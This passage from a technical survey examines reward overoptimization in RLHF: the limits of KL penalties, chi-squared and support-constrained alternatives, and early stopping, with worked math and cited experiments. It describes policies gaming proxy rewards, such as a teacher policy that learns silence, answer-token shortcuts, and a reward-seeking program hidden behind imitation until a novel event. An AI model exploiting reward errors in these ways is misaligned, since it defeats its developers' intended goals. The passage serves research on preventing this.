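Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reason is that

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β),

so reweighting by the proxy reweights the true reward and the error separately. Lowering β can then only raise the average true reward. If both are normal and the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, a tenth of every point gained is still genuine. The argument requires Z, the sum that normalizes the best policy, to be finite at every β. Exponential tails count as light under the paper's definition but make Z infinite when β is small, so the result really needs lighter tails than that.

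Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under optimization, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also consider that a better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models might have had heavy tails.

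In the one-dimensional example, the best policy loses true reward even though the proxy's error has a light tail, because the error and the true reward are dependent. The proxy is 2x − 0.25 and the true reward is 2x − x², so the error is x² − 0.25. Under the reference policy, the probability that the error exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−2t). But the x² term raises the error and lowers the true reward, and at β = 0.05 the best policy's average true reward was −80.25.

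True reward can stop growing even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the true reward V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all responses with very high proxy scores have those scores because of the error, so their true reward is at most 1. As the score threshold rises, their average true reward approaches 1, because responses with higher V are much more likely to reach the threshold. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0, but true reward stops growing in either case.

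El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish optimization that becomes useless for the true goal from optimization that harms it, and prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Let the true reward and the error be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, the average true reward is then about

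m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which means true reward rises with proxy reward, and they call this outcome benign. Without that assumption, true reward can fall as proxy reward rises. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers true reward by a quarter of a point, even though both tails are light.

In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the true reward averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors occur mostly when the true reward is small. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², responses with proxy rewards above 1,000 have an average true reward of about one millionth. A policy that gave these responses 0.1% of the time would lose only 0.1% of its true reward, while one that gave only these responses would lose almost all of it.

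### When the reference policy is an imitator

KL anchoring has another weakness even when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reference policy is usually a language model that learned to predict human text, so it only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such an imitator only weakly constrains a policy in novel situations.

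Suppose that people never take a certain action and that the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitator is an excellent model by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from people, because it sometimes takes the action that people never take.

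The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives every computer program that might describe people's behavior a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length. For any program that fits the data so far, a second program can copy it until an unprecedented event occurs and then switch to seeking reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. The data can't change this ratio because both programs have made the same predictions so far. Once the event occurs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ), so a policy that adopts this behavior has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats. With Δ = 100, the limit is 69 nats in total, whether the policy takes a thousand more actions or a billion.

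The KL divergence is small when the new event and the reward are both simple to describe. More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as rated by a sentiment classifier. They built the policy so that its total KL divergence over a 256-token episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats, rather than using a penalty.

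With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the 20-nat policy above plain Mixtral in only 11.3% of cases, and the 10-nat policy in 15.3%.

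With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy probably diverged more from human behavior than from Mixtral's. Longer episodes spread the same total budget over more tokens, but silence was about as frequent as in shorter episodes at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a low divergence per token does not guarantee ordinary behavior.

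The experiment supports the claim that a policy can redirect an imitator towards a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple in general, because silence is simple whatever the reward.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator from earlier work. The imitator keeps a set of models of human behavior that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one plausible model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator then gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

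If the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never assigns a higher probability than the true model does. The density ratio between a policy and the imitator is then always at least as large as the ratio between the policy and the person, and the same holds for the KL divergence. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. Developers can make it as likely as they wish that the set always contains the true model by setting the plausibility threshold low enough.

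A low threshold also admits more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Requests become rarer with experience, because the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Several separately trained networks could approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where errors could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. Staying close to human behavior could also keep a policy from doing much better than people.

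### Changing only the answer

The KL divergence of a long response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so a policy can keep the penalty small by changing only the tokens that determine the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mathematical reasoning without known answers. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and those that end in the most common answer receive a reward.

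Their proof compares raising this reward by changing the whole line of reasoning with raising it by changing the final answer. The per-token penalty is never negative, so the first adds a penalty at many tokens and the second at only a few. Since the reward depends only on agreement between answers, the penalty favors changing mainly the answer. For example, raising the probability of three answer tokens from 0.1 to nearly 1 adds about 7 nats, while shifting 1,000 reasoning tokens by 0.05 nats each adds 50. At β = 0.005, the value in the experiments, the 7 nats become a penalty of 0.035.

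The measurements match the argument. Under majority voting, KL divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. The model eventually gave the same answer to different problems, and in long runs its accuracy fell almost to zero while its overall KL divergence stayed low. Training stayed stable when Ye and colleagues blocked updates to the answer tokens or gave these tokens a quarter of the usual training signal from the answer reward. At half the signal, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters it soon collapsed. The reward came from the model's own votes, so the results don't show how often a learned reward model would allow the same shortcut.

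### Collapse onto part of the reference

A policy can also drop most of the reference policy's responses while incurring only a small KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in ten equally likely ways, and the trained policy nearly always uses one of them, giving each of the others a probability of one in a million. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), is then only 2.3 nats. The forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), is 10.1 nats because it averages over the reference policy's responses, most of which the trained policy has almost abandoned. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

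*ARMOR* tested reverse KL penalties on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training ran without a penalty until accuracy on competition problems peaked, then continued with the penalty from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference policy. With the coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in accuracy. At β = 1, accuracy held steady but did not improve. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced reverse KL but had reduced forward KL much less.

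The high forward KL indicates that the policy had dropped some of the reference's responses. The researchers interpret this as collapse onto shortcuts, but the KL doesn't show whether the dropped responses were the ones that worked on new problems. Because the reward was the correctness of the final answer, the decline came from poor generalization, not from an error in a learned reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the exact optimum has nonzero probabilities. But those probabilities can be negligible, and a network may be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests what happens when it can't, using small models where each token depends only on the one before it. Across eight random reference models at β = 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but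 with little variety. Their forward KL divergence from the target distribution averaged 5.86. Another policy of the same form achieved 0.95, but it produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

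## Chi-squared penalties and support constraints

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows slowly as the ratio increases. In the heavy-tail example, a group of responses with a density ratio of one billion added only 0.021 nats to the penalty, because it made up 0.1% of the policy's output. Some researchers penalize the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Others forbid responses that the data don't support, or measure the distance between responses by something other than probability.

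### Squaring the density ratio

Write ρ(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) for the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π₀[ (ρ − 1)² ] = E_π[ ρ ] − 1.

The first form averages the squared deviation of the ratio from 1 over the reference policy's responses. The second averages the ratio over the policy's own responses and subtracts 1, which gives the same value. When the probability of the ornate response rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio is 5 for that response and 0.56 for the other, so the chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.78. The KL divergence for the same change is 0.51 nats.

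In the heavy-tail example, the rare group adds 0.001 × 10⁹ to the average ratio. The shift therefore has a chi-squared divergence of about one million, although its KL divergence is at most 0.028 nats. Raising the score threshold from 10⁶ to 10⁸ lowers the KL divergence to 0.0027 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence to 100 million.

If the proxy reward has finite standard deviation s under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average proxy reward to s√χ², so a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain. The tails in the example are just heavy enough to make s infinite. If scores are capped at one million, s is about 5, and a divergence of 0.01 allows a gain of at most half a point.

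With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − c)/β ),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights are linear in the reward, whereas a KL penalty makes them exponential. For rewards with range R, the density ratio can't exceed 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with 485 million under a KL penalty. The 3,000-word response that leads by 27 points and has a reference probability of one in a million would get a probability of at most 28 in a million at β = 1. The best policy would always give it only if β were 0.000027 or less.

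The table applies both penalties to the straight-line proxy of the one-dimensional example.

| β | Mean of x, chi-squared penalty | Average true reward, chi-squared penalty | Average true reward, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.083 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −24 |
| 0.0085 | 1.34 | 0.84 | about −80 |
| 0.00038 | 1.77 | 0.38 | about −80 |

The proxy still has its maximum at x = 10, but linear weights can't offset the rapid fall in the reference density. Reducing β from 0.083 by a factor of more than 200 still leaves the true reward well above the reference policy's average of −0.25. Under the KL penalty, halving β from its best value loses the entire gain.

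### From error on the data to error under the policy

Chi-squared divergence also limits how wrong the reward model can be about a new policy. Let e(y) be the proxy reward minus the true reward. Its average size under the policy is the average of ρ|e| under the reference, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ |e| ] = E_π₀[ ρ |e| ] ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π₀)) · √( E_π₀[ e² ] ).

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on responses like those in the data, if the comparisons come from the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the bound for differences between two responses' rewards, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' zero point. The paper calls 1 + χ² the coverage coefficient, C. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has C = 1/p. If the error on the data is 0.1 points,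 the average error for such a policy is at most 1 point when p is one in a hundred, and at most 100 points when p is one in a million.

KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on a group of responses with reference probability 10⁻¹², which it overrates by 100,000 points. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1. A policy that produces responses from this group 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference, but the reward model overrates its responses by 100 points on average, as much as the chi-squared bound allows for this policy.

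The bound can also be very loose. In the one-dimensional example, the error on the data is 0.35. For the policy with mean 1, C is 55, so the bound is 2.6, while the proxy overestimates the reward by 1 on average. For the policy with mean 2, C is 8.9 million, so the bound is about 1,050, while the average overestimate is 4.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r = β ln ρ + β ln Z, so developers can treat β ln ρ as the reward and put it into the Bradley-Terry loss:

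−E[ ln σ( β ln ρ(y⁺) − β ln ρ(y⁻) ) ].

Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This method has a built-in KL anchor and never searches for responses that a reward model scores highly, so one might expect it to avoid overoptimization.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts using DPO and two variants, IPO (squared-error loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). The experiments covered seven values of the anchoring strength β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak anchoring, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little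 or no decline with IPO. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely predicted the win rate among models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the data leaving unlabelled responses unconstrained, as also happens with reward models. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal density ratios. This is true of a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B, but also of one that almost always gives C, which appears in no comparison. When they trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

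### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues' χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln ρ in the loss with ρ + ln ρ and clipping the difference between the two responses' terms. The added ρ corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the link between ratio and reward.

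Suppose a response scores one point more than another whose density ratio ρ is 1. At β = 0.05, DPO's formula requires ln ρ = 20, a ratio of 485 million. With χPO, ρ + ln ρ = 21 and the ratio is about 18.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. With probability at least 1 − δ and a well-chosen β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

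V e^(2R) √( C(π′) ln(N/δ) / n ).

In this bound, n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, R is the range of the true reward, and V is a limit on the reward differences that the policies imply. The amount of data needed to match a policy grows in proportion to that policy's own coverage coefficient. For DPO and other methods without pessimism, it generally grows with the coefficient of the worst-covered policy available.

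The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the available policies include the best one under the penalty, and that training finds the minimum of the loss. The best β depends on quantities unknown in advance. The factor e^(2R) grows exponentially with the range of the reward, as in the guarantee for PET.

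Another drawback is that the method gains little from good responses that are rare in the reference. A four-response example shows this, though Huang and colleagues use it to argue that χPO balances caution and reward better than DPO. With n = 100, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time, two rare responses 0.5% of the time each, and a response with reward 0 the rest of the time. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and there is about a 13% chance that 100 comparisons contain neither. Huang and colleagues examine the case where neither appears and the reward model confuses the two. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy gives the wrong rare response 60% of the time, and its average reward is 0.20. χPO gives the wrong rare response 3% of the time and the safe response 93% of the time, and its average reward is 0.47.

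If the reward model happens to pick the right rare response, the KL-penalized policy earns 0.80 and χPO only 0.50. When both cases are equally likely, the KL-penalized policy does slightly better on average (0.50 versus 0.48). In this example, chi-squared regularization protects against the bad case but gives up most of the gain in the good one. That trade-off is more worthwhile when an optimizer searches many unfamiliar responses, because the highest-scoring ones are then more likely to be overrated.

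Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarization task, using a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

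The best results of the two methods differ by less than the standard error. A poor choice of β or too much training does less damage to χPO, as in the one-dimensional example, though it still lost 8 points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05. At equal β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would differ at equal divergence.

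### Penalizing visited states

For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in each action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the original policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits.

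Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of k over the states and actions that the original, or base, policy visits. After dividing each reward by its standard deviation there, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/k) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − k²) χ² ) ),

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward can contribute at most √((1 − k²)χ²) to the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that is genuine. In the one-dimensional example, k is 0.94. For the policy with mean 0.5, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.63, and the actual gain is 0.75. For the policy with mean 1, the guaranteed amount is negative, although the actual gain is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

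They tested the penalties in four simulated environments and on a language model. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
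| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Penalizing changes in the distribution of visited states, rather than actions, mattered most for glucose control, where action penalties gave no improvement over the base policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a smaller difference except in the gridworld. A language model that writes one response per prompt effectively takes a single action, so both distributions are the same. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was within the variation between runs.

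Developers can't compute the occupancy measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the logarithm of the density ratio. The penalty exponentiates this estimate, which magnifies the network's errors. The theoretical penalty strength depends on k, and estimating k requires some measurements of the true reward. Even then, the formula may not guarantee any gain over the base policy.

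### Forbidding unsupported tokens

A support constraint lets the policy choose freely among responses that the data cover and excludes the rest. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applies this constraint to individual tokens. The reward model keeps its language-modeling head, which learns to predict the next token of responses in the reward model's training data. If the head gives a token a probability below 10⁻⁴, the method treats the token as unsupported and sets the predicted value of continuing from it to −15, lower than any ordinary value, so the policy learns to avoid it. The paper proves that an idealized version with exact values converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

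The researchers checked whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They paired responses from ordinary PPO training with responses from the starting model and measured how often the proxy ranked each pair the same way as a gold model. In three runs, it did so for 72% to 76% of pairs with only supported tokens, but for 58% to 62% of the others. With proxy models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, the constrained policy's gold reward rose throughout training, while gold reward declined under most alternatives, including ensembles of reward models.

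In another test, GPT-4o judged policies trained on human-style preference data. After 158 steps, the constrained policy beat the starting model 62% of the time, versus 47% for ordinary PPO and 52% for an ensemble that used the lowest of several scores. In a separate comparison, DPO won 26% of the time against the constrained policy.

Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well. Improvement was slower at 10⁻³, which excluded too much, and at 10⁻⁷, which probably excluded too little. The constraint rules out any good response that needs an excluded token, however high its reward. It also permits long strings of tokens that are individually plausible but unfamiliar as a whole. In the four-response example, a head that estimated the probabilities accurately would allow both rare responses, because 0.5% is far above the threshold, so it wouldn't protect against confusing them. For new prompts, the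 data may not support any suitable response.

### A critic that recognizes the data

Density ratios are not very informative for designs such as molecules when two distributions hardly overlap. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far, on average, the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If the proxy's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the distribution by a Wasserstein distance W can raise the average error by at most LW. This bound relies on a limit on the error's slope instead of the density ratios used in the chi-squared bound.

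Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, estimate this distance with a critic, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant that learns to score the data high and the optimizer's designs low. The search should then accept only designs that score at least as high as the data's average. In practice, the method maximizes

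f(x) − λ ( E_data[ c(x′) ] − c(x) ),

where f is the surrogate and c the critic. It chooses λ anew during the search from 200 candidate values and periodically retrains the critic on the latest designs.

One task was to find molecules that score high for repelling water. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data had two or more carbon rings, and the surrogate's typical error was 25.5 on these, compared with 4.6 overall. An unconstrained search produced a two-ring molecule that scored poorly. With the critic, the search produced a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, almost twice the best value in the data.

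Over eight tasks with one proposed design each, the critic combined with Bayesian optimization (a search guided by a statistical model of the surrogate) ranked 3.8 on average. Conservative objective models came next at 5.5, and Bayesian optimization alone ranked 8.8. Results varied by task. In a robot design task, the critic's proposal scored 0.71, below both the best conservative models' result of 0.90 and a design already in the data that scored 0.88. No fixed λ worked well on all eight tasks, so the method needs its adaptive rule, which only approximates the intended constraint. Some designs in the data necessarily score below the data's average, and a search that enforced the constraint exactly would reject them along with good designs that are equally unusual.

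### Distance inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures distance in a space that the reward model learns. The model compresses each response into a short, noisy vector before scoring it. It is trained to predict preferences accurately and is penalized for retaining other information about the response. The policy's penalty is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance between this vector and the mean vector of the reference responses, the same form as the paper's deduction for uncertainty. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not increase when the wording changes greatly but the vector stays the same.

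Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were usually outliers in this space. The same pattern did not appear in the hidden vectors of an ordinary reward model, so the method requires training a specialized reward model.

Comparisons that use the same reward model isolate the effect of the penalty. With Llama 2 7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred responses from the policy trained with the distance penalty in 57% of cases and those from the policy trained with a KL penalty in 13%, with ties in the rest. The distance penalty beat no penalty by only 28% to 24%, which suggests that the KL penalty made the policy much less helpful. On harmlessness prompts, the distance penalty won 30% to 24% against the KL penalty and 39% to 16% against no penalty.

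The penalty applies to any unusual response, good or bad, so it can discourage a useful kind of response that the reference policy rarely gives. It can also miss the same flaws as the reward model. If the compression discards the feature that makes a response bad, the response's vector can lie near the center of the reference responses, where the penalty is small.

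## Early stopping

Penalties on KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or hidden distance change the objective that the policy maximizes. Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged but ends the search before it finishes. In RLHF, developers can use it as an optimizer-side limit by cutting short the policy's training, or as a reward-side limit by cutting short the reward model's training. In linear models, the latter closely resembles weight decay.

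### Stopping the reward model's training

Suppose we fit the slope a of the straight-line proxy by gradient descent from zero, using half the mean squared error as the loss. Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The slope grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.25a, so

a(t) = 2 (1 − e^(−t/4)).

More generally, when features are uncorrelated, the coefficient of a feature with variance v in the data reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of its fully trained value after training for time t. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction v / (v + λ). When both fractions are small, they are about vt and v/λ, so stopping at time t acts much like weight decay with λ = 1/t.

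The effect on the maximum is similar too. The slope is positive at every t above 0, so the line has its maximum at x = 10 however early training stops. If the reward model has x² as a second feature, the coefficient of x is 2(1 − e^(−t/4)) and the coefficient of x² is −(1 − e^(−t/8)), which puts the maximum at

x = 1 + e^(−t/8).

The extrapolated reward maximum starts near x = 2, where the true reward is 0, and approaches the true maximum at x = 1 only with long training. Stopping early therefore makes the extrapolated maximum worse in this case.

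When the training data are comparisons, the first gradient step from zero weights points in the same direction as the weights learned under strong decay. Later steps depend increasingly on the hardest pairs, as the learned weights do under weak decay. Stopping early also limits how much scores grow under the Bradley-Terry loss.

For nonlinear networks, *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that early stopping is exactly equivalent to a different penalty, on the length of the path the weights travel. Under idealized continuous training, this penalty doesn't alter the path but ends training once the gradient of the loss has shrunk to a level set by the penalty's strength and the distance travelled. This stopping rule needs no held-out data, but it doesn't account for how the network scores unfamiliar responses.

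*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used a single pass over the comparisons to prevent overfitting. Gao and colleagues found no difference in gold reward between one pass and four, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. This is weak evidence about longer training, because the smaller dataset had only 2,000 comparisons and the reward model trained on it barely beat guessing. Its held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A reward model that had learned more from its data might have responded differently to extra passes.

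### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments remain the standard reference on how long to train the policy. They used a gold reward model in place of human judges, and the policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations.

They optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, for which they calculated the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's average score set to zero, they fitted the gold reward with

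R = d (α − γd) for best-of-n, and

R = d (α − γ ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The other formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2γ) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/γ − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also give the reward lost by stopping before or after the peak.

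| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The one-dimensional example follows the best-of-n formula exactly. When the policy's mean is μ, the gain in true reward is R = 2μ − μ² and the KL divergence is 2μ². If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then R = d(√2 − d/2), which peaks at a KL divergence of 2 nats. Stopping early therefore loses less true reward than stopping late by the same factor.

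Gao and colleagues link the constant α to independent, normally distributed errors, which slow the rise in gold reward but can't reverse it. They expect the fall, and most of the constant γ, to come from the policy leaving the region of the reward model's training data. As the proxy reward models grew larger, γ shrank smoothly while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning, so the peak in gold reward moved further out.

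A larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimization method mattered much more than policy size. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning much too early. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

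Developers can also stop to collect new labels and then continue. Splitting the total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds γd ln k to the final gold reward if the constants stay the same and the stage distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

### When a KL penalty acts like stopping

In another set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping earlier would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without improving the gold reward.

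"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that an explicit KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward model score reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows its movement away from the initial one. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers didn't know why.

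The one-dimensional example shows how early stopping and a KL penalty can be equivalent. The policy is a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 0.25, and its mean μ is trained by gradient ascent on the average proxy reward, 2μ − 0.25. The mean moves right at a constant speed of 2 and reaches 1 at time 0.5, which gives the same policy that a KL penalty selects at β = 0.5. Stopping at any time t gives the policy for β = 0.25/t. The KL divergence is 8t², and Gao and colleagues also saw roughly quadratic growth in their runs without a penalty. Adding a penalty slows the mean and eventually halts it, but the policy passes through the same distributions, so the true reward at each divergence doesn't change.

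If weight decay halves the proxy's slope, the mean reaches 1 at time 1 instead of 0.5. Weight decay would then protect a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps, but make no difference to one who stops at a chosen KL divergence. Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradients, so with Adam the time would hardly change.

The equivalence fails when a policy can move in several directions. Suppose each response has a second number z, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference policy, and the proxy has a slope of 2 in both x and z. Gradient ascent moves both means equally. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, each mean is 0.20 and the proxy gain is 0.78. A given move in z adds 25 times as much KL as the same move in x, so the best policy at 2 nats has means of 0.98 in x and 0.04 in z, and its proxy gain is 2.04. A penalty can therefore yield more proxy reward per nat than early stopping,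 but whether this improves the true reward depends on the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues found no such improvement in their experiment.

For image generators, however, *Flow-GRPO* (2025) found that a KL penalty was not equivalent to early stopping. With a suitable penalty, the model took longer to train but reached the same high reward as without one and kept its image quality. Without the penalty, quality and diversity declined. This result and that of Gao and colleagues can both be true, because *Flow-GRPO* compared models at equal proxy reward, while Gao and colleagues compared gold rewards at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' penalized policies had a higher proxy reward at each divergence. At equal proxy reward, they were therefore closer to the reference policy and, past the peak in gold reward, had a higher gold reward.

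Any limit that slows training could look useful merely because the runs are compared at a fixed step. *NormGuard* (2026) tested a penalty on norm growth in an image generator and found that stopping the unpenalized run earlier did not account for the improvement.

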